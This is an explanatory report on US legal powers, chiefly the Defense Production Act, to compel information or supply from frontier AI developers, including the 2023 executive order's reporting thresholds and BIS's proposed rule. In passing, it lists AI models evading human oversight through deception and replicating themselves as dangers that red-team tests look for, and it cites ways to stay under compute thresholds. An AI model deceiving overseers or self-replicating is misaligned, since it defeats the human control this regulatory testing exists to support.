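# Can the Defense Production Act reach AI developers that refuse government contracts?

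## What power does the government have over an AI developer that will not sign a contract?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress passed it early in the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for weapons programs, disaster relief and medical supplies. President Biden first applied it to AI in October 2023, when he required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, to report information to the government, including their safety test results (Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supply its model on the Pentagon's terms (Grantham-Philips,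 *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

Government agencies usually influence AI developers by attaching conditions to what they buy. A developer can avoid those conditions by declining the sale, but parts of the Defense Production Act apply without the developer's consent.

### How contract conditions work

Federal agencies buy AI in several ways, most often as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Lawfare explains that the regulation generally steers agencies toward customary commercial terms for commercial products. The military also uses "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the regulation. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy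 by Contract*, points out that these contain only the safeguards and dispute procedures that the two sides negotiate. Under either approach, a company becomes bound by a condition when it signs a contract that contains it.

A contract clause issued in autumn 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for the civilian side of government, shows some of what the government can ask for as a buyer. It covers purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and of products in which such a model is a material feature. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government of any material change that makes the model's output more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or degrades its performance. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias,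 truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The clause overrides the seller's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's note *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

A contractor that builds a government product on another firm's model must also pass most of these duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer can therefore come under the clause without dealing with an agency, but only if it agrees to the subcontract. The clause does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business.

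Contract-based leverage is influence the government gains by attaching conditions to purchases, and it binds only firms that accept the contract. Tillipman calls the growing reliance on it "regulation by contract" and contrasts it with statutes, which also bind people who never agreed to them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the military decides what it wants to buy, companies decide what they will sell and on what conditions, and a company that considers some use of its technology unsafe can decline to provide it.

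The government's leverage over a developer that refuses a contract depends on how much the developer loses by refusing. The obvious loss is revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Tillipman. A firm may also lose influence over industry norms. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observes that the Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can become de facto rules outside the military. The government can also increase these losses. After Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic challenged both steps in court. Withholding business punishes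 a developer that refuses, but it does not give the government the developer's model or any view of how the developer trains and tests it.

### The gap, and four things the government might want

A developer with no federal contracts can train and sell a model as capable as any the government buys without owing any of the duties in the GSA clause. Congress could close this gap with a general AI statute. But Axios described a "regulatory vacuum" in March 2026, and in September the vice president advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Officials who want something from an unwilling developer therefore have to turn to existing statutes.

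What they want could be any of four things, and a power that secures one of them may be useless for another.

- **Information** is what the developer already knows or can write down, such as which models it is training, how it guards them against theft and what its own safety tests found.
- **Testing** means that government staff examine the model themselves. They need access to a working copy, and the developer's paperwork will not do.
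- **Supply** means that the government gets to use the model, possibly for purposes or on terms that the developer dislikes.
- **Limits on release** concern everyone else. Here the government wants the developer to delay a model, restrict it, or keep it from the public or from certain customers.

The GSA clause gives an agency some information, a right to test the model, and supply of the model. Even when a developer signs, the clause does little to restrict the model's release, because the developer can still sell the same model to everyone else if the agency suspends its own use.

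### Where the Act came from

Congress modelled the Act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave the president and his departments broad power to regulate industry (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congressional Research Service). The 1942 statute let the president require companies to accept military orders, put those orders ahead of private ones, and allocate materials. It also let him demand the information, records and reports needed to enforce these controls. Much of this authority lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, President Truman asked for it back, and Congress passed the Act on September 8.

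The original law had seven titles and reached much further into the economy than the present one. *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's study for the Army War College, describes a statute written to speed up mobilization, with powers to requisition equipment and control wages and prices alongside the powers over production. Congress let four titles lapse in 1953 and formally repealed them in 2009: Title II (requisitioning property), Title IV (wages and prices), Title V (labor disputes) and Title VI (consumer and real estate credit). Without Title II, the Act no longer contains a general power to take private property outright, which matters for any dispute over a company's technology.

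Three titles remain, and most of their powers expire unless Congress renews them.

Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president require a company to accept a defense order and perform it ahead of other work. An order with this status is a "rated order" in the regulations. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means controlling how they are distributed and on what conditions.

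Title III, which covers expanding production, lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that make things needed for national defense.

Title VII contains the general provisions, including the rules for voluntary agreements between companies and the definitions that set the scope of the other two titles. Section 705, in the same title, lets the president demand information, reports and records from any person.

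U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, and state and local governments. It defines "defense contractor" more narrowly, as someone who has entered into a contract with the United States to supply goods or services for the national defense. Congress used "person" rather than "defense contractor" in both section 705 and the part of Title I that makes companies accept orders.

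### What counts as "national defense"

The main powers all require a connection to the national defense, so their reach depends on the definition of that phrase. The 1950 definition covered the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense" (quoted in Neenan and Nicastro). The present definition lists programs instead of agencies. It includes military and energy production, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "any directly related activity", emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

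Congress's main additions to the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" were emergency preparedness in 1994, infrastructure protection and restoration in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations in 2009, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would widen the definition again to emphasize public health events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Critics think the widening has already gone too far. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a law made to mobilize industry for war has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy.

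The definition is a broad list, but it does not include AI or computing. An official who wants to use the Act on an AI developer has to tie the developer's work to something on the list, such as military production or the protection of critical infrastructure. Some of the entries are narrower than they sound. For instance, the four kinds of effort that the Act gives to explain "homeland security" all concern terrorism.

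### Who exercises the powers

The Act gives its powers to the president, who delegates them to agencies, at present through President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012). The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the Act and stresses that it is a standing arrangement, so agencies do not have to wait for an emergency before they use it.

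The order divides the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, and Defense has water. Commerce has "all other materials, services, and facilities". An AI model fits none of the first five categories, so it falls to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system of rated orders.

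Before any of the six secretaries can act, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security, depending on the subject, must also determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. For a military program, the Secretary of Defense makes that determination, although Commerce writes the rules for the order itself. Commerce long ago delegated its authority to rate orders to the Pentagon, which told Congress that it puts a priority rating in virtually all eligible contracts, as Neenan and Nicastro note. Most rated orders are thus routine paperwork between the military and willing companies.

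The order also delegates Title VII powers, including the subpoena power in section 705, to the agency heads for use in their own areas. President Trump amended the order in March and September 2026, but both changes concerned energy. The later one, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), gave the Secretary of the Interior a share of the energy powers and did not change Commerce's authority over everything else.

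The best-known recent use of the Act outside the military came during the pandemic. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, Levin's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. Title I gave the government's order priority over other orders, but the government still paid for the ventilators.

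### Two powers that compel

A company can turn down a Title III loan or stay out of a voluntary agreement, but it must comply with a valid demand for information under section 705 or a valid order under Title I, and willfully refusing either is a crime.

Under section 705, the government can require a company to answer questions, produce records or give testimony, but the company keeps its product, its customers and its freedom not to sell to the government. Under Title I, the government can require a company to serve a customer it may not have chosen ahead of those it chose, or to submit to government control over where its goods and services go. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement relied on the power to obtain information, while the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to compel supply.

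Each power is also tied to the national defense in a different way. A Title I order must itself promote the national defense. A section 705 demand must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, which Congress has specified includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Act contains no separate power to require testing or limit release, so an official who wants to impose either on an unwilling developer must derive that authority from the power over information or supply.

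## What information can the Act compel, and how?

Almost all of the government's power to demand information under the Act comes from the first two sentences of section 705. The first allows the president to obtain information from "any person", by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", when the president considers it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In the second, Congress confirmed that this power extends to "industry studies" of defense capacity. The rest of the section mainly limits the power and sets penalties for resisting it.

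In practice, BIS uses the Act's power to compel information the most, through compulsory surveys of American industries. Its survey regulations are in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Who has to answer

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, a "person" can be a university, a charity or a labor union as well as a business. When BIS issued the regulations, it explained in the Federal Register (2015) that a firm's distance from the product under study does not matter, because a supplier of raw materials may be several transactions away from the finished product and still know something that BIS needs.

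Section 705 refers to the "United States industrial base", which the Act does not define. The nearest defined term is "domestic industrial base", which covers domestic sources that supply the national defense or would reasonably be expected to. A developer that turns down all military work might argue that nobody should expect it to supply the military. This argument would probably not excuse it from answering, because officials can question any person about the industrial base, including people outside it.

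BIS can exempt some recipients, including those that have no physical presence in the United States, have no connection with the subject of the survey, or have been in business for less than a year. A newly founded AI company could ask for that last exemption, but BIS decides whether to grant it. BIS can also excuse anyone for whom answering would be impractical or take too much time.

A nondisclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse a company from answering, because BIS treats the duty to answer as superseding private agreements. Section 707 of the Act supports this by protecting a company from damages and penalties that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later holds the order invalid.

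### What officials can demand

Officials can require a company to hand over existing information, write reports, and keep records that it would not otherwise keep. They can inspect its books, records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. An AI developer might therefore have to hand over old test results, write an account of how it protects its models from theft, or send an engineer to answer questions under oath.

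The section gives the recipient a few procedural rights. Someone who testifies under subpoena can bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. A company can keep its original documents where it normally stores them if it gives the government a certified copy.

Section 705 is much clearer authority for obtaining an AI developer's own test results than for having government staff repeat the tests. The closest it comes to a power to test a model is the right to inspect "premises or property". An official might argue that a trained model on a company's servers is property, and that inspecting it includes running it. But the phrase comes at the end of a list of books, records and other writings, and Congress did not mention experiments or working copies. The BIS regulations repeat the inspection wording and then deal almost entirely with written questionnaires.

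### What the information has to be for

A demand for information is clearly connected to administering the Act when officials are checking whether a company has complied with a rated order, but less clearly when they want to study a whole industry and have not yet decided to take any action.

BIS and its predecessors had been running compulsory studies of that kind since the mid-1980s. In 2003, Congress gave the practice a firmer legal basis by adding the sentence on industry studies. Under that sentence, the president's authority "includes" these studies, so they are one permitted use of section 705 among others.

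BIS reads its mandate broadly. Under its regulations, the studies are a basis for recommendations on the international competitiveness of particular industries, as well as their ability to meet defense needs. The Act's opening findings give this reading some support by stating that the competitiveness of the wider economy affects the industrial capacity on which defense relies. When BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that AI developers report on a continuing basis, it cited both this finding and the 2003 sentence.

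### What has to happen before a demand

Congress told the president to issue regulations setting two conditions that must be met before officials use section 705. A "competent authority" must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency can provide adequate and authoritative data.

BIS assigns both checks to its own staff and interprets the second narrowly. A survey may ask for information that another agency already holds if BIS cannot get it from that agency. For example, companies give some basic data to the Census Bureau, which by law cannot release information about a specific company, so BIS can ask the company for the same data. Section 705 does not require officials to declare an emergency, suspect wrongdoing or get a judge's approval before they send a demand.

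The Paperwork Reduction Act provides a further check. Under this law, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the forms that agencies send to the public. If a survey falls under the law and does not display a valid OMB control number, the government cannot punish anyone for ignoring it. OMB is part of the executive branch, so its review does little to restrain a president who wants the information, but a company has a simple defense if BIS skips the review.

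Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations under the Act from the ordinary rulemaking procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act but sets similar ones. An agency must publish a regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for comment, consider every comment, and respond in writing when it issues the final version. It can put a temporary regulation into force immediately if it finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make the normal process impracticable, but it must still take comments before making the regulation final.

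These duties apply to regulations. Because section 705 also allows demands by "subpoena, or otherwise", BIS can send a survey to a company without writing a new regulation for it. A standing duty on every company that meets some description does require a regulation, and BIS used the comment process when it proposed one for AI in 2024. BIS received only two comments on its general survey rules in 2015. It judged one to be unrelated to the subject and made no changes in response to either.

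### Confidentiality and its exceptions

Section 705 protects information if the president deems it confidential or if the person who supplies it asks for confidential treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security deems all survey responses confidential, so companies do not have to ask. It tells recipients that the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain their answers or to find out whether they took part. Anyone who willfully discloses protected information can face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

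The main exception lets officials publish or disclose confidential information if they determine that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". For BIS surveys, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the agency, makes that decision. Section 705 does not require the under secretary to warn the company first.

A company's survey answers are also less protected from other parts of the government than from the public. BIS promises not to share individual responses with any "non-government entity", and it carries out many surveys for other agencies. An AI developer in a dispute with the Pentagon could not rely on that promise to keep its answers from the Pentagon. BIS states on its survey page that individual responses will not affect an organization's eligibility for government funding, but the regulations do not include this assurance.

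### What happens to a company that refuses

If a company's answer is incomplete, BIS can begin by returning it and setting a deadline for a better one. It treats a response as inadequate if the company gives totals where the survey asked for specifics. A request for an exemption or more time does not suspend the deadline, and extensions generally last no more than two weeks.

If the company still does not comply, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to testify or produce the documents. The company can then argue to a judge that the demand goes beyond the Act. If it loses and disobeys the order, the court can punish it for contempt. Section 706 also lets the government ask a court for an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to do so.

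The maximum criminal penalty for willful refusal under section 705 is a $10,000 fine, one year in prison, or both. A company that answers late or incorrectly through an honest mistake does not commit this offense, because prosecutors must prove the failure was willful.

For a frontier developer, $10,000 is trivial. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, which is 20,000 times as much. In its 2024 proposal, BIS expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to train models large enough to trigger the reporting duty, because doing so requires "vast computing power".

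The $10,000 fine may even be smaller than the cost of answering. BIS estimates that an ordinary survey takes a company 11 hours on average, and it values an hour of staff time at $57.78, so a response costs about $640. It expected the AI reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total across no more than 15 companies, which comes to at least $19,000 per company each year at the same rate. AI engineers also earn far more than the federal salary on which BIS based that rate. A company that considered only the $10,000 fine would save money by refusing. The general federal statute on criminal fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, may allow a court to impose more, but even a fine twenty times larger would be minor for a company of this size.

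Prison and contempt are more serious threats. An executive who willfully withheld information could go to prison. Section 705 sets no dollar limit on punishment for contempt, and judges can impose fines that grow with each day of disobedience. A court order is therefore the government's strongest means of getting information from a wealthy company, but it takes time, and the government must defend its demand before a judge.

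BIS does not seem to expect every company to answer even its ordinary surveys. In its 2025 cost estimates, it assumed that 75 percent of recipients would respond, although response is mandatory. Some of the remaining 25 percent may be exempt.

### An ordinary survey, from request to report

In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon launched a survey of about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), the Pentagon wants to know why approving printed parts for military use takes so long and costs so much. Manufacturers have to qualify the raw material, machine calibration, software and shape of the finished part together, which can take years of testing. Small firms and newcomers to defense work find this especially hard.

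Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveys usually start with this kind of request from another agency. Many agencies cannot afford to run such surveys or have no legal power to make companies answer, according to *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a statement that BIS prepared for OMB in 2025. After settling the scope, BIS normally drafts a questionnaire and tests it with government and university experts and companies in the industry. It also visits some facilities.

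BIS then needs clearance from OMB. BIS used to seek a separate authorization for each survey, which could take a long time. It now has a "generic clearance" that covers surveys of many industries under one control number, so it can move faster when the questions follow the usual pattern. Most surveys cover a company's finances, employment, suppliers, production and research, plus a few questions specific to the industry. The additive manufacturing survey asks about spending on equipment, how heavily firms use their machines, where they get powder and other feedstock, and how they integrate software.

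BIS and the agency that requested the survey choose recipients who are likely to have relevant information. Recipients of this survey include makers of printers and materials, providers of printing services, and manufacturers that print parts. BIS began sending digital notices on November 16, 2026. Under its usual procedure, each recipient gets a personalized letter and a fact sheet, and fills in a spreadsheet with three years of past data and an estimate for one future year. An authorized company official must certify that the answers are complete and correct. BIS typically asks small firms for less detail.

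The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) typically delivers a final report 12 to 18 months after the other agency's formal request. The report combines the answers so that readers cannot identify a company, and adds findings and recommendations. BIS's *Industrial Base Assessments* lists the armed services, Congress and industry associations as customers for these reports. The Pentagon plans to use the additive manufacturing results to set common standards for approving parts, shape its purchasing policies and direct investment.

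Earlier surveys have covered industries from flu vaccines to rocket propulsion. One on microelectronics was compulsory for organizations that support the design, production or distribution of chips in the United States, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has finished collecting the data and published an initial report. The survey program is small. In 2025, BIS estimated that it runs at most three assessments at a time and budgeted for four employees at a total cost of $576,876 a year.

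### How continuing AI reports differ

The Biden administration presented AI reporting as an extension of this work. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) announced the proposed rule, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, said it would "build on BIS's long history conducting defense industrial base surveys." BIS had already sent AI companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. It planned to put the continuing reports under the same section of the Act, OMB clearance and confidentiality rules as its other surveys.

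The proposed AI rule would have required developers to report every quarter, including on activities they planned for the next six months. BIS's ordinary surveys ask mostly about the past, and in 2015 BIS described them as "one-time exercises". BIS also chooses the recipients of an ordinary survey and writes to them, while AI developers would have had to recognize that the rule applied to them and come forward.

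The work would have fallen on far fewer companies. At the usual average of 11 hours each, 500 additive manufacturers would spend about 5,500 hours in total on their one-time survey. BIS expected at most 15 AI companies to spend nearly that many hours every year on their answers, or at least 330 hours each.

Combining answers also protects a company less when the group is small. A total from 500 manufacturers reveals little about any one of them, but a total from five AI developers might let a competitor infer a lot about one of the others. Totals would also have been of limited use to BIS, which needed each developer's individual answers to determine which models were secure enough for defense products.

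## What did the 2023 executive order make frontier developers report?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, the most powerful AI models. It also required reports from anyone with a very large computing cluster, a group of linked machines that can train a model together. Both requirements applied whether or not the developer or cluster owner had a government contract.

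The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), bases these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act as a whole. BIS later relied specifically on section 705. The reports' stated purpose is to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure.

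### Which models the order covered

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". A model has to have five features to fit the definition:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from patterns in raw data and not from labels that people have added.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training.
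- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of the last feature. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model with some other dangerous ability could also qualify.

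A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous abilities. A chatbot that refuses to discuss weapons could therefore count if the underlying model could give useful answers.

The fifth feature would have been hard to apply on its own, because the order required reports on planned training as well, and a developer often cannot tell whether a model has a dangerous ability until it has trained and tested the model. Biden therefore covered "potential" dual-use foundation models and told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for which models and clusters had to be reported. Until the secretary did so, the order's own thresholds applied, which measured computing power rather than danger.

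### What the reports had to contain

Developers had to provide "information, reports, or records" on three subjects, and to keep doing so "on an ongoing basis".

The first thing developers had to report was any current or planned activity related to training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model. This included the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected training from sophisticated threats, such as tampering by a foreign intelligence service. Because planned activity counted, a company would have had to tell the government about a model long before it told customers or competitors.

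Developers also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how the developer protected them. The weights are the model's learned parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Ownership and possession can differ when, for example, a developer stores its weights on a cloud company's servers. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights themselves. The law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) describes this item as information on the ownership of the data fed to the model, but the order refers only to the weights.

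Finally, developers had to report how a finished model performed in relevant red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In red-team tests, testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior in a model. Developers also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's results on these tests.

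NIST's guidance was not due until late July 2024, about six months after the reports were supposed to begin. For the time in between, the order required the results of any red-team testing that the company had conducted on four dangers:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
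- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread.

Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty also covered cloud providers that did not develop any models. Officials could have used these reports to spot an organization that had the means to train a covered model but had not reported plans to train one.

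A separate part of section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train models on their services. Biden based that part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on responding to foreign threats, rather than on the Defense Production Act.

### The interim thresholds

The main reporting threshold for a model was training that used more than 10^26 (1 followed by 26 zeros) operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

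The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the main threshold, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses. The definition of a dual-use foundation model requires at least tens of billions of parameters and applicability across a wide range of contexts, and a model that works only with genetic sequences may meet neither requirement. The order nonetheless directed the secretary to require compliance for "any model" over the threshold.

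The threshold for clusters was based on computing speed rather than total computation. A cluster counted if it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, its machines were in a single data center, and the network connecting them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition distinguishes a cluster that can train one large model from unrelated servers in the same building.

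### How much computing power this is

A common rule of thumb estimates the computing power needed for training from the size of the model and the amount of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do, only those count.

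Suppose a developer trains a model that uses all of its one trillion (10^12) parameters for every token. Each token then takes 6 × 10^12 operations, so training reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. By the same rule, this implies about 16 trillion tokens. Meta's model was trained on nearly as much text as the trillion-parameter example, but it reached only 38 percent of the threshold because it was less than half the size.

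A cluster at the reporting threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, but chips rarely reach their maximum during training because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of that speed, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would pass the threshold for biological models in about 42 minutes.

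A developer could still train a covered model on a cluster too small to report. Training on a cluster half as fast would take 58 days instead of 29, and the developer would have to report the model but not the cluster.

The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were widely used for AI training in 2024, if the chips use 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers, each chip is about twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify which kind of arithmetic to count.

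### Which of today's models would be covered

The largest current models are well above the main threshold. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or five times the threshold. xAI would have to report on Grok 4 if the order were still in force. The 2026 online essay *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well.

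Outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power developers use to train models because developers do not publish enough detail. When Epoch AI lacks information about a model's training, it can infer the computing power from the model's benchmark scores. In Epoch's checks, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch speculatively estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The order's threshold falls inside that range, so Anthropic would know whether the order would have covered the model, but an outsider cannot be sure.

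While the order was in force, few if any finished models were large enough to require reporting. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The duty to report planned and current training could still have applied to xAI before the revocation. From such reports, the government would mainly have learned about computing clusters and about models that were still planned or in training.

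Since then, the number of covered models has probably grown quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its more cautious scenario gave about 10 and its more aggressive one about 80. Unless Commerce kept raising the threshold, it would have received reports on many models no longer among the most capable.

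Clusters have also grown. Epoch AI's 2026 summary describes an Anthropic and Amazon data center in New Carlisle with the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of its maximum speed on a single model, the whole data center would reach 10^26 operations in about four days. Epoch AI has since described SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center, according to a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*.

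A threshold based on training can also miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a system trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it does more computing each time someone uses it. For instance, it might generate many answers and choose among them, or reason longer before it answers. The paper also lists ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. It concludes that thresholds remain useful for a first screening of models but do not govern what happens after training.

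The government would also have had to rely heavily on companies' own reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the American order nor the EU's AI Act created an independent technical way to check that a developer had reported its computing power accurately or disclosed every training run. Officials could have used section 705 to inspect a company's records, but they would first have needed a reason to do so.

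### The first demands, January 2024

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. According to Akin, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced at a Stanford event that the administration was preparing to use the Act this way.

Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) said that agencies had used the Act "to compel" developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". It said companies also had to report large computing clusters.

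The government has not published a list of the companies that received the survey. Officials had told OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon that the requirement was coming, according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. That makes them likely recipients, but it does not show that they received or answered the survey.

At least some companies answered the survey, because BIS wrote in the Federal Register in September 2024 that it had collected information through it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the initial responses came from "major AI developers and compute providers", but did not name them or say how many there were. Because of BIS's confidentiality rules, the public cannot tell whether any company refused, what test results the government received, or whether officials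 acted on them.

BIS later described the exercise as a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Because a single survey could not provide the continuing reports that the order required, BIS proposed a permanent rule.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposal on September 11, 2024, and gave the public until October 11 to comment. The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. It could also have covered universities and research centers. It generally would not have covered a foreign company that trained its models abroad.

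The proposal kept the main threshold for models but changed several of the order's other conditions.

| | Executive Order 14110 (interim) | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
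| Cluster network | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | Single data center | No such condition |

Requiring a faster network would have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-location condition could have brought in others, because a company could no longer avoid reporting by dividing its machines between neighboring buildings. "Without sparsity" means without a shortcut in which a chip skips calculations involving zeros. Chipmakers sometimes advertise speeds that assume this shortcut, so the rule specified speeds without it.

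BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without that instruction, a company could have counted the pair as one and reported half as much computing power.

The proposal was less clear about training in stages. The order's threshold applied to all the computing power used to train a model, but the proposed rule's applied to a "training run". BIS defined a training run to include initial training and later fine-tuning, but it did not say whether developers had to add the stages together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would have passed the threshold only if it had to add the two.

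#### How the reports would have worked

A company with a covered training run or cluster would have had to email BIS by the next quarterly deadline (January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15). The email would have had to include any covered activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

A company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or answer. It would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions from BIS, although it could request more time. A company that stopped all covered activity would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

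For example, a developer that planned to start training a large model in August would have had to notify BIS by April 15. If BIS sent its questions on May 1, the answers would have been due by May 31, more than two months before training began.

Under this schedule, a company that moved quickly could have released a model before its notice was due. A developer that decided in late April to train a model and finished within a month could have released it in June, but its next notice would not have been due until July 15. Companies usually plan training runs of this size well in advance, so this would probably have been rare in 2024, but faster clusters make such quick training easier.

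BIS's questions would have covered the three subjects in the order. The proposed rule added a fourth, "other information" about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS listed this topic among those that section 4.2 required, but it does not appear in the order. The proposed rule also would have allowed BIS to ask about subjects beyond these four, so companies could not have known from the rule alone everything they would have to report.

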